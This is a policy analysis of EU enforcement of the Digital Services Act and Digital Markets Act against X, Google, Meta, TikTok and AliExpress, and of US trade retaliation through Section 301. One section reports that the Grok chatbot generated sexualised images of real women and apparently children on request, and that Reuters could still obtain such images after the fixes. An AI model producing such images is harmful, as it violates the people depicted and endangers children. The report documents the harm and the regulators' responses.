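The Commission opened its first formal DSA investigation on 18 December 2023, against X. Almost two years later, it fined the company €120 million for three breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). One was the blue checkmark, which used to mean that X had verified an account but was now available for anyone to buy. The others were a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. None concerned what people may post.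 The Commission left the more contentious parts of the investigation, on illegal content and the manipulation of information, for later.

Whether the €120 million fine was lenient depends on which businesses count as part of the company. X's revenue was probably around $3 billion a year, so the fine was nearly 5% of X's revenue, close to the legal maximum. If the calculation includes Tesla and Elon Musk's other businesses, the fine was little more than 0.1% of the combined revenue.

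Musk responded by closing the Commission's advertising account on X. This had little effect, because the Commission had stopped paying for advertisements there two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*. X also went to the EU's General Court, where its arguments include claims of procedural flaws and bias, according to Slaughter and May.

X still drew up a plan to comply, promising to improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data, and drop the terms that forbid them to collect it automatically. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) records that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak. The Commission accepted it anyway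 in July 2026, after clarifying several points. X has until January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit, which will be the first outside check of whether it has changed, more than three years after the investigation began.

In September 2026 the US government asked to join the case on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) calls the case the first challenge to a DSA penalty to reach the General Court. The department objects that the Commission disregarded the corporate structure to hold Musk personally liable, and involved his American companies that have nothing to do with X. It also accuses the Commission of reaching companies that don't operate in Europe. That complaint may have some merit for Tesla or SpaceX, but X runs its European service through a company in Dublin.

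The argument over which company counts as the "provider" could matter more for chatbots than the arguments about blue checkmarks. If only the subsidiary that provides the service counts, a rich parent company could keep the maximum fine low by putting its European chatbot in a subsidiary with little revenue.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to make such laws and was ready to defend the fine, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). He expected no effect on trade talks. Unusually, the United States opposes the Commission in this case while appearing alongside it in Latombe's appeal over the Data Privacy Framework.

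### Google

The Commission opened its DMA case against Google on the same day as those against Apple and Meta, but took 28 months to reach a decision. The Commission objected that Google displayed its own services more prominently than competitors' in search results, and that its app store, Google Play, restricted developers who wanted to send customers to cheaper offers elsewhere. On 23 July 2026 it fined Google €460 million for the first practice and €430 million for the second.

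Google was slow to change its search results. The European Commission's decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), records that Google's compliance report of March 2025 contained no changes since the previous March. By the time of the fine, however, Google had started testing new layouts and revised its Play terms. The Commission described the progress as "substantial" for free services such as hotels and flights and "good" for Google Play. It gave Google 60 days to finish the work.

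On 8 September, Google introduced the new search results in the EU and kept the old layout elsewhere. One specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two others with less detail and then a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without live prices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, reports that an unnamed Google official called this the biggest drop in quality in Google Search's history. Nobody outside Google can check that, since all the figures come from the company. Google benefits if European users blame the Commission, but its complaint may still be partly true.

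Google is also fighting other DMA orders. In September, it appealed decisions that would make it share search data with competitors and that, it argues, would weaken security on Android phones (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*).

Rijo (2026) explains in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the Commission treats a function as separate from a search engine if people use it for something other than searching the internet, such as playing solitaire or translating a phrase. OpenAI could use the same reasoning to argue that its search-engine duties do not cover personal conversations with ChatGPT.

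### Do the rules single out American companies?

The record under the DSA contradicts this claim. The Commission imposed the largest DSA fine so far on AliExpress, the Chinese online marketplace, in July 2026. It found that AliExpress had overestimated how well it detected illegal products and had not properly considered how its recommendations and advertising could promote them. Investigators found counterfeits, unsafe toys and potentially dangerous cosmetics still on sale after someone had reported them. Temu, another Chinese marketplace, received the second-largest fine. The two fines account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines.

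AliExpress called its fine disproportionate. Jahangir (2026) notes in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the company had already made binding commitments in June 2025, which settled other parts of the investigation. The Commission found that these commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification. A chatbot company could have the same problem if it promises to "reduce emotional dependency" without saying how to measure it.

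The Commission has also pursued European businesses over children's safety. In March 2026 it issued preliminary findings against four pornography sites that let in visitors who clicked to confirm they were over 18, as The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* reports. The companies behind all four operate from Cyprus or the Czech Republic.

American critics have a better case against the DMA. Its size thresholds cover very few companies, nearly all of them American. The text doesn't mention nationality, but legislators knew which companies they were writing it for. Defenders can correctly reply that these companies also control the main app stores, search engines and social networks in Europe. Neither point matters much for most child-safety rules, since the proposed EU KIDS Act would apply to a French or Chinese companion app as well as to ChatGPT.

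### Children on Instagram and Facebook

The European Commission opened its investigation of how Meta protects minors on 16 May 2024 and took almost two years to issue a first preliminary finding. Meta's terms exclude children under 13, but a ten-year-old can open an account by entering a false date of birth. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) cites evidence that roughly 10–12% of European children under 13 use Instagram or Facebook. Reporting a child's account can take seven clicks to reach the form, and the report often leads to no action.

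The legal reasoning could easily extend to chatbots. The Commission argues that a company must enforce its own minimum age and assess the risks to children below that age. In Meta's case, it applied its 2025 guidelines on minors. OpenAI also has a minimum age of 13, and its new DSA duties include the same kind of risk assessment.

In July 2026, the European Commission issued a second preliminary finding against Meta, concerning the same features as its finding against TikTok, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), the Commission criticises Meta for not properly assessing how these features affect users' physical and mental well-being, including that of minors. Meta can contest both findings, and neither has yet led to a fine.

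The Commission has moved at a similar pace against TikTok. It opened a case in February 2024 and reached a preliminary finding on addictive design two years later. In November 2026 it added a second preliminary finding on "rabbit holes", the tendency of TikTok's feed to show users more and more of the same harmful material.

The European Commission can act much faster when it threatens to suspend a feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain, TikTok Lite, that gave users vouchers for watching videos. The Commission worried that the rewards would be addictive, particularly for children, and warned that it might suspend them. TikTok withdrew the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment not to bring them back anywhere in the EU. But the feature was new and earned TikTok little in Europe, so it was easy to give up. Meta would find it much harder to give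 up the recommendations that keep people on Instagram.

Meta has settled one smaller part of its DSA case. According to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026), it avoided a fine on 30 November 2026 by promising to simplify the process for reporting illegal posts, which had taken up to 20 clicks. Three days later the Commission issued another preliminary finding against Meta, over scam advertisements.

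### Grok

The closest precedent for a conflict over chatbots and children began at the end of December 2025. X had made it easy to alter photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner, xAI. Users posted requests under pictures of real women and girls, and Grok replied publicly with versions that showed them in bikinis, transparent clothing or sexual poses.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued in 2023, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group scaled up its results from a sample of 20,000 images, so the estimate for children is based on only about 100 pictures. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material. The sample can't establish that, because a court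 might not find every sexualised image illegal. But even if only a tenth were illegal, Grok would have produced about 200 illegal images of children a day.

Authorities on several continents responded within weeks.

| Place | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| EU | The Commission ordered X to preserve documents on 8 January 2026 and opened a DSA investigation on 26 January. Ireland's data regulator opened a GDPR inquiry in February. |
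| France | Prosecutors widened an existing criminal investigation of X, searched its Paris office in February and summoned Musk for an interview in April. |
| UK | Ofcom opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The data regulator followed in February. |
| United States | California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and demanded two days later that xAI stop. Thirty-five attorneys general sent the company a joint letter. |
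| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | All three blocked Grok in January and restored access by early February, after the company promised safeguards. |
| India | The technology ministry gave X 72 hours to act. X deleted about 600 accounts and blocked about 3,500 posts. |

xAI first limited Grok's image tool on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later X announced two stricter measures. It stopped Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing, and it applied this to users everywhere. It also blocked users from generating new images of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only in countries where such images are illegal. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards could still obtain sexualised pictures, even after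 telling it that the people shown had not consented.

X adopted one worldwide rule and one local rule on the same day. The worldwide rule can't be credited to the EU alone, because by then two Asian countries had blocked Grok, Ofcom was investigating, and California had just opened its own investigation. The blocks were the fastest penalty. Indonesia acted about two weeks after the images began to spread, while the Commission took a month to open a case.

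American politicians were much more willing to defend X against a ban than to defend the images. Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, warned that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X, and a Republican congresswoman threatened to seek sanctions against the country. The Pentagon announced in the same week that it would start using Grok. But Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that the images were unacceptable, and the Senate unanimously passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them.

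The case also exposed gaps in European and British law. X is a platform, so both the DSA and the Online Safety Act apply to what Grok posts there. Ofcom decided it could not investigate the separate Grok app in the same way, because the Act has a gap for standalone chatbots.

Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports under the DSA without assessing Grok in any of them. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a system connected to it. Her argument is persuasive, because otherwise a platform could avoid assessing its most dangerous feature by giving it a separate name.

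The Commission's investigation remained open in early December 2026, more than ten months after it began. *Le Monde* reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to increase X's value. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits accuse xAI of leaving out standard safeguards and training Grok on abuse material. Vergnolle asks what the Commission can achieve against harms that are less clearly illegal, such as emotional dependency, if it can't secure a result in this case.

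### Did American pressure slow or soften enforcement?

The European Commission took more than twice the Digital Markets Act (DMA) target of 12 months to reach its decision in the Google case. *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) mentions reports that officials held the decision back because they worried about Trump's reaction. More than 60 organisations signed a letter asking the Commission to enforce the law more effectively.

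A senior Commission official told *The Guardian* that the timing had nothing to do with tariffs and that officials did not know how Trump was likely to react. The second claim is hard to take literally, since Trump had threatened trade measures after an earlier Google fine. Competition commissioner Teresa Ribera's explanation, that the cases were complicated, is more plausible. The search decision covers nine services and is 153 pages long, and regulators reportedly gave Google extra time to propose solutions.

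The AliExpress case supports her, because it also took 28 months and no American president objected to it. But the time between preliminary finding and fine is consistent with American pressure delaying final decisions. It was 16 months for Google and 17 for X, compared with 10 for Temu and 13 for AliExpress. However, Apple and Meta waited only 10 months, and six cases are too few to separate the effect of politics from the difficulty of each investigation.

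An antitrust case outside the DMA provides more direct evidence. In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, stopped the Commission from announcing a fine on Google's advertising business. The Commission announced the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Trade officials could evidently delay a decision against an American company, at least briefly, but they did not prevent it or keep the fine small.

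The DMA fines were much smaller. The €460 million for search was 0.13% of Alphabet's turnover, or a little over one-hundredth of the maximum. In 2017 the Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring just its shopping service, although that conduct had lasted much longer. AliExpress's fine was between 0.4% and 0.5% of the revenue of its parent, Alibaba, and Temu's was a similar share of its parent's revenue. For each breach, the Chinese groups therefore paid about three times as much relative to their size as Apple, Meta or Google did.

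One weakness of this comparison is that the fines on Chinese companies came under a different law with a lower maximum. The Commission was also lenient with those companies, and Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that it counted the DSA's novelty in AliExpress's favour. A regulator enforcing a new law has reasons to start with moderate fines that will survive an appeal, regardless of who is US president. American threats still very probably influenced the amounts for Apple, Meta and Google, because the Commission had wide discretion and good reason to avoid a fine in the billions.

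The Commission's clearest concessions may be in what it chose to pursue. It fined X first for checkmarks and archives, and accepted a plan that its own advisory board of national regulators considered inadequate. With Google, it left AI-generated search summaries for further talks. Officials could defend each choice as a sensible way to avoid years of litigation and still get results. Together, the choices suggest that the Commission prefers narrow cases and negotiated changes when the company is American and the subject is politically sensitive. AliExpress also settled part of its case but still received the largest fine.

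American pressure has achieved much less against the laws themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology laws that would loosen parts of the GDPR. Part of the package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the AI Act's main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. American companies and officials had asked for weaker rules, but so had dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The Commission drew much of its case for simpler rules from Mario Draghi's report on Europe's weak competitiveness, which came out before Trump's re-election.

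The omnibus did not change the main duties or the maximum fines in the DSA and the DMA, the two laws that Washington attacked most often. Legislators even used the Digital Omnibus on AI to add a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs or produce child abuse images. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing its existing rules against Grok.

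## Does Washington retaliate through trade, and does it work?

Since 2019 the US government has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital taxes and technology rules, but it has yet to collect any tariff imposed specifically for that reason. Canada, under similar pressure, gave up its digital tax within two days. The threats seem to work better against measures that have not yet taken effect than against established laws, so the EU KIDS Act, which is still a proposal, may be more vulnerable to them.

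### How a Section 301 case runs

USTR can open a Section 301 case on its own or after a petition, for example from an American company. It must request consultations with the foreign government, and it invites written comments and usually holds a hearing. In a case on German drug prices that it opened in June 2026, USTR took comments until 10 August and planned a hearing for late September. It was examining whether Germany's practices were "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdened American commerce, the same test it would apply to most technology rules.

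If USTR finds against the foreign government, it proposes a response, takes comments on that too, and then decides. The law generally gives it 12 months to reach a finding and another 30 days to act, though it can delay action by up to 180 days.

The test is easy to meet, because a practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any trade agreement, and USTR both investigates the practice and decides whether it meets the test. Ingham (2026), in *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, lists tariffs, other import restrictions and the withdrawal of trade concessions among the possible responses. TechInformed adds fees or restrictions on foreign services. The response can also target an unrelated industry, so a dispute about an app store could end in a tariff on French cheese or a fee on German software.

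USTR's trade cases move at very different speeds. On 15 July 2025 it opened a case against Brazil that covered digital trade, ethanol, deforestation and other complaints. It announced its finding on 1 June 2026 and its action on 15 July, a year after opening the case. The hearing on the proposed action began only nine days before that decision, according to USTR's *Public Hearing on Proposed Responsive Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2026), so the witnesses probably had little influence. USTR moved much faster in 60 cases about forced labour, which it opened on 12 March 2026 and which led to tariffs on 23 July. At those speeds, a case opened in early December 2026 could produce tariffs between mid-April and December 2027.

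### What changed after the Supreme Court's ruling

In 2025 Trump imposed his broadest tariffs under a 1977 emergency-powers law, which required no investigation. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorise tariffs. Trump replaced those tariffs with a 10% tariff on most imports under another law, which allows such a tariff for only 150 days unless Congress extends it.

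Section 301 was the obvious replacement because it sets no maximum rate and no similarly short deadline. In March, USTR opened two sets of investigations covering 59 countries and the EU. In *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming*, Townsend, Lo and colleagues (2026) already expected new tariffs to replace the ones the court had struck down. The forced-labour tariffs arrived as the 150 days ran out. When officials know which tariffs they need before they start investigating, their findings are likely to support those tariffs.

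The ruling helps Europe because Trump can no longer use the emergency law to impose a tariff within days of a social media post. But a tariff imposed under Section 301 instead would be harder to overturn in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court upheld large Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods.

Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 may also give Washington a faster route. It allows tariffs of up to 50% on countries that discriminate against American commerce, without the long procedure of Section 301. No president had imposed tariffs under it until Trump used it against Canada in July 2026. The courts could still limit its use, but a European government cannot count on months of warning before tariffs take effect.

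### What came of the threats

| Trigger | Threat | What Washington did | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French digital services tax, 2019 | Tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of goods | Announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of goods, then suspended them | 12 months from opening to announcement | France delayed collection in 2020 but kept the tax |
| Digital taxes in ten other jurisdictions, 2020 | Tariffs | Announced 25% tariffs on six countries and suspended them the same day | 12 months from opening | The four European countries among the six kept their taxes |
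| Canadian digital services tax, June 2025 | An end to trade talks, and a new tariff | Broke off the talks | 2 days | Canada dropped the tax |
| General trade dispute with the EU, July 2025 | 30% tariff on EU goods | Agreed on 15% for most goods | 6 weeks from threat to joint statement | The EU ruled out one kind of digital fee but kept the DSA and DMA |
| Google advertising fine, September 2025 | Section 301 case | Had opened no case by May 2026 | 8 months | The fine stood |
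| X fine, December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | Had opened no case by May 2026 | 5 months | The fine stood |
| British digital tax and other rules, December 2025 | Pressure in trade talks | Paused a technology deal | 3 months after signing the deal | Britain kept the tax |
| European digital taxes, June 2026 | 100% tariffs | Had announced no such tariff by mid-November | 5 months | France still had its tax a month after the threat |
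| Google DMA fine, July 2026 | Section 301 case and a "substantial" tariff | Had announced no formal opening by mid-November | 4 months | The fine stood |

### The taxes on digital companies

A digital services tax is a national tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. France adopted a 3% tax in July 2019, and USTR opened its case before the law was final. In December, USTR found the tax discriminatory. The following month, President Emmanuel Macron and Trump agreed on a truce under which France put off collecting the tax until the end of 2020.

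In July 2020, USTR still announced tariffs on French goods such as cosmetics and handbags, but postponed them for six months. France resumed collecting its digital tax. In January 2021, just as the tariffs were due to start, USTR suspended them to coordinate its response with the other digital-tax cases. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists digital taxes in 11 jurisdictions, including France.

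USTR closed four of the ten newer cases because the governments had not adopted a tax. In June 2021 it announced tariffs on about $2.1 billion of goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, set to raise roughly as much as the taxes would take from American companies. The Biden administration then settled the cases in return for a promise that the governments would drop their taxes once a global tax agreement took effect. The agreement never took effect, so the European taxes stayed in place.

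Canada's tax lasted a much shorter time. The first payments, which covered several years of revenue, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks and said he would set a new tariff within a week. Canada cancelled the tax on the evening of 29 June, and the talks resumed.

The concession did not protect Canada for long. Trump raised the main tariff rate on Canadian goods to 35% that August and imposed the Section 338 tariffs a year later. Canada is also unusually vulnerable, because about three-quarters of its goods exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc.

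Some of the most effective pressure may have left little evidence. India abolished its tax on online advertising in April 2025, while trying to avoid new American tariffs. In July 2025 the European Commission left a digital levy out of its proposals for financing the EU budget, although officials had discussed one. Both had other reasons, but dropping a tax plan is an easy concession, especially if the public has hardly noticed it.

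### What the 2025 trade deal said about technology

Trump and von der Leyen reached the Turnberry agreement on 27 July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. The United States would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. USTR's *Ambassador Jamieson Greer Issues Statement on U.S.-EU Deal* (2025) also mentioned $750 billion in European energy purchases and $600 billion in investments.

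In the statement's short digital section, the EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would have made companies such as Netflix pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. Both sides promised to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not specify which barriers they meant. The Commission maintained that it had conceded nothing on the DSA or DMA. Four days after the statement, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that kept digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

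The vague wording soon caused trouble. In December 2025 Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the deal contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025). The Commission could reply that its rules do not discriminate. Each side could accuse the other of breaking the deal, and neither could prove it from the text.

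By then American officials had also linked technology rules to steel. On 24 November 2025 Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick met the EU's trade ministers and set conditions for reducing the 50% American tariff on European steel. Lutnick wanted softer digital rules in return. Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also attended, and had presented the digital omnibus only the week before (Eunews, 2025).

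USTR responded to the December fine on X with a new kind of threat. It named European service companies that it might target, including DHL, the software company SAP and the advertising group Publicis, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. It also named Mistral AI, the French maker of a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. A person familiar with the plans said the administration was preparing a Section 301 case, but USTR's list of investigations still contained no such case in May 2026.

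In the same month, the United States paused a technology partnership it had signed with Britain in September. According to press reports, American officials were frustrated with Britain's positions on food standards and digital regulation, including its digital services tax. Because they had several complaints, it is unclear how much each one mattered. Britain still had the tax in July 2026.

After talks in Washington in April 2026, Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, proposed a "digital dialogue" but told Euronews (2026), "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation." Greer was making demands of other countries too. South Korea had promised in writing not to apply its digital laws in a discriminatory way, and IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026) reports that Greer said he was "holding their feet to the fire" and could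 still use Section 301.

### The investigation announced in July 2026

Trump returned to digital taxes in June 2026, threatening a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France gave up its tax. Later that month he extended the threat to imports from any EU country planning a new digital tax, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports. The Commission did not back down, according to China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026).

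The fine on Google under the DMA followed on 23 July. Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), saying that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". He also complained that EU fines on Google added up to more than 2% of the EU's budget, a larger "contribution" than many member states make. This is misleading because it compares fines from more than one year with a single year's budget. Fines also reduce what member states have to pay into the budget, so they do not give the Commission extra money to spend.

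On 24 July Trump said the United States would immediately open a Section 301 investigation. He wanted the fines "entirely reversed" and expected a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The European Parliament had approved the EU–US trade deal only a month earlier (Argus Media, *US levels new tariff threat against EU*, 2026).

Trump described the subject of the investigation as the practice of "robbing" American companies, without naming the laws it would cover. Some members of Congress had just asked him to investigate both the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) focused on the DMA. The choice of law matters for children because the DSA protects them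 much more than the DMA does.

USTR would also have to show a burden on American commerce. The law firm Steptoe suggests American technology companies spend up to $50 billion a year complying with the DMA and the DSA, but it reaches that figure by assuming they spend 2% of their worldwide revenue on compliance. A serious investigation would need the companies' actual costs for each law.

The "immediate" investigation had probably not begun by mid-November, almost four months after Trump's post. Since the post, USTR had issued press releases on matters as small as labour complaints at individual Mexican factories, but had not announced an investigation of European technology rules. It had announced its other new cases that year, and it needs a public notice to collect comments.

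Officials may have held the case back deliberately to keep it available for the next negotiation, since opening it would set a legal deadline and could end in a tariff that American importers have to pay. Or they may have been busy rebuilding the general tariffs. They also had other complaints about Europe. In August they pressed the EU over its supply-chain law, which it had already weakened, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). In the autumn, USTR began examining the EU's carbon tax on imports, as Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reports.

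The tariff that USTR proposed in late November 2026 comes from a separate dispute over manufacturing capacity. USTR (2026) found that 14 economies have excess capacity and called this unreasonable and a burden on American commerce. USTR (2026) had opened the investigations behind that finding in March, four months before the Google fine, so they did not begin as retaliation for it. The proposed rate also matches the ceiling in the Turnberry agreement, which suggests that officials wanted to restore the 2025 rate on firmer legal ground. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 5 January 2027.

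Negotiators could still connect the two disputes. Washington could offer concessions on a proposed tariff in return for changes to technology rules, as Lutnick tried to do with steel.

### How often did the threats work?

In two of the nine episodes in the table, USTR formally decided on tariffs over digital taxes, but it suspended both sets before collecting anything. EU exports faced the 15% tariff from August 2025, but Trump was then imposing tariffs on most of the world and justified them mainly by trade deficits. In two more episodes, the United States broke off talks with Canada and paused its deal with Britain instead of using tariffs. Canada was the only government in the table to give up an existing law.

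One success in nine is a poor record, but the sample is too small and mixed for a reliable success rate. Seven of the nine episodes fall between June 2025 and July 2026, under one president, and several were part of the same dispute. Some concerned taxes and others fines. The most recent threats could still lead to tariffs. The table also omits plans that governments quietly abandoned, which would raise the success rate, and private threats that governments ignored, which would lower it.

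USTR completed its case against Brazil, and it ended in tariffs, so the threats should not be treated as empty. The table leaves the case out because USTR combined digital trade with so many other complaints.

Supporters of retaliation also think threats alone have failed with Europe. ITIF (2026) welcomed Trump's announcement and cited a letter from 25 House members who had urged him to act, but conceded that the EU's general approach to American companies "has not changed". ITIF takes this as a reason for stronger measures, though it could equally be a reason to doubt they would work, since the EU has kept its main technology laws while its exporters already faced higher tariffs. Pressure has probably done more to reduce fines than to change laws.

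### How Europe could answer

The EU's most powerful response is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Trump's demand that the Commission reverse its fines or face a tariff fits that definition closely.

The Commission normally has up to four months to examine the case. The member states then decide whether coercion exists, which requires the votes of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. The EU must try to negotiate before the Commission imposes countermeasures. These steps could easily take most of a year, although governments could move faster if they agreed.

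Besides tariffs on goods, the EU's countermeasures could include restricting American companies' access to public contracts, limiting trade in services or suspending some intellectual property rights. The power to limit trade in services gives the EU more leverage, because the United States exports more services to the EU than it imports from there. But Europeans depend on many of those services. If the EU restricted American AI companies to defend a rule on chatbots, European schools and businesses could lose access to products they use every day.

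The EU responded to the tariffs of 2025 by preparing ordinary counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, not by using the instrument, and it suspended them after the Turnberry agreement. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland. Macron called on the EU to use the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within days, before the EU had to decide. European resistance may have contributed to his decision, although financial markets had also fallen and NATO's secretary-general had offered him a way out.

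Member states hesitate partly because German carmakers and Irish drug companies sell heavily to the United States and would suffer first if the dispute escalated. Many governments also rely on American weapons and intelligence, and worry about American support for Ukraine. If a vote on a finding of coercion failed, it would show Washington that Europe was divided.

The EU could also complain to the World Trade Organization, but even if it won, the United States could block the ruling by appealing to a body that has been unable to hear cases since 2019. The EU has most often responded by rejecting the threat in public, offering talks and waiting. This has worked fairly well so far, because USTR has not carried out its threats over the fines. It would work less well against a tariff already in force, since European exporters would lose money during the talks.

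### Would Washington retaliate over a child-safety rule?

None of the nine episodes began with a rule written to protect children. Apart from the general tariff dispute, they were about taxes, competition, advertising and transparency. The British case may come closest, because the "digital regulation" that American officials objected to probably included the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on children's safety online. The State Department's warning to Britain over Grok concerned a possible ban on X, not a rule for children.

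A US trade case could affect children's rules even if nobody in Washington mentioned them. The Commission's case over under-13s on Instagram and Facebook is based on the DSA. If USTR found the whole DSA unreasonable and demanded its repeal, the EU would also have to defend the law's obligations to protect minors. European officials should therefore insist that any American complaint name specific articles.

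The EU KIDS Act would be harder to retaliate against because it does not single out American companies. USTR could still call it unreasonable, but Section 301 directs officials to consider, where appropriate, how the United States treats foreign companies. The EU could point out that California already applies its companion chatbot law to European companies. It would also be difficult to decide how large a tariff should be. USTR was able to match its 2021 tariffs to the expected tax revenue, but a ban on designs that foster dependency raises no revenue. Officials would have to estimate how much money American companies would lose if European teenagers talked to their chatbots less, and defend that estimate in public.

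Washington could more easily attack age checks and the memory limit. Both could affect adult users of American products, and US officials could call them technical barriers to trade without arguing against child protection. A large fine on OpenAI would be riskier still, because fines have triggered most of the recent threats against the EU. Trump could respond to the amount and the company's nationality, whatever the fine was for.

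An open US trade investigation did not stop Brazil from passing this kind of law. In September 2025, two months after USTR began investigating its digital trade practices, Brazil adopted a broad law on children's online safety that also covers American services. This is limited evidence of how the EU would respond, because Brazil's government was already in open conflict with Trump and had less to lose.

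USTR's press release titles did not mention the EU KIDS Act between 17 September 2026, when the Commission proposed it, and mid-November. This is weak evidence that USTR is indifferent, because trade officials often raise objections in meetings first. USTR's annual report on foreign trade barriers will be a better early sign. USTR published the last edition on 31 March, and it asked for comments on the 2027 edition three days before the Commission proposed the act. If the act appears in the 2027 edition, American companies will be able to cite an official complaint while the European Parliament and the Council are still negotiating the text.

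## Are these rules an attack on free speech?

American critics of European technology rules object on grounds of free speech as well as trade, and they often merge three complaints. The first is that European law restricts what Americans may say or read. The second is that any law limiting what a chatbot may say restricts speech, whether it is passed in Sacramento or Brussels. The third is that age checks stop adults from using a service anonymously. These complaints need separate answers because one can apply to a rule when the others don't. For example, if OpenAI stops ChatGPT from flirting with fourteen-year-olds in Italy, Americans lose nothing, but an adult in Milan may have to prove his age.

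### Washington's campaign against foreign "censorship"

On 21 August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to technology companies about the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act. CyberInsider's *FTC warns tech giants against enabling foreign censorship and surveillance* lists 13 recipients, including Alphabet, Meta, Snap and X but not OpenAI or Character Technologies. Ferguson wrote that a company may be deceiving Americans if it censors them to satisfy a foreign government, because they do not expect it to do so. He added that the company may also be acting unfairly if it applies a foreign country's rules to people outside that country.

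IAPP's *A view from DC* called these legal theories novel. A company could weaken the deception argument by announcing the change and the reason for it. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. That would be hard if the foreign rule protected children. The argument would also be awkward for the FTC because, a month after the letter, it ordered several of the same companies to explain how they protect children from companion chatbots. The letter invited the companies to meetings and did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. It is not known to have led to an enforcement case.

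Republican staff on the House Judiciary Committee made the complaint more fully in *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) and its sequel, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026). They argue that platforms usually have one worldwide set of content rules, so when a company tightens them under pressure from the European Commission, the change also affects Americans. The committee has subpoenaed ten companies, including OpenAI in November 2025, for their communications with European officials. Both reports are interim, and the investigation was still open when the second came out in February 2026.

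The US government has also acted against individuals. On 23 December 2025 it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who championed the DSA, and four campaigners. NewsNation's *Judge blocks deportation of UK man targeted by Trump administration* names the campaigners as Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon, who lead the German group HateAid. Ahmed runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which estimated a few weeks later how many sexualised images Grok had produced. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of organising efforts to make American platforms punish American opinions.

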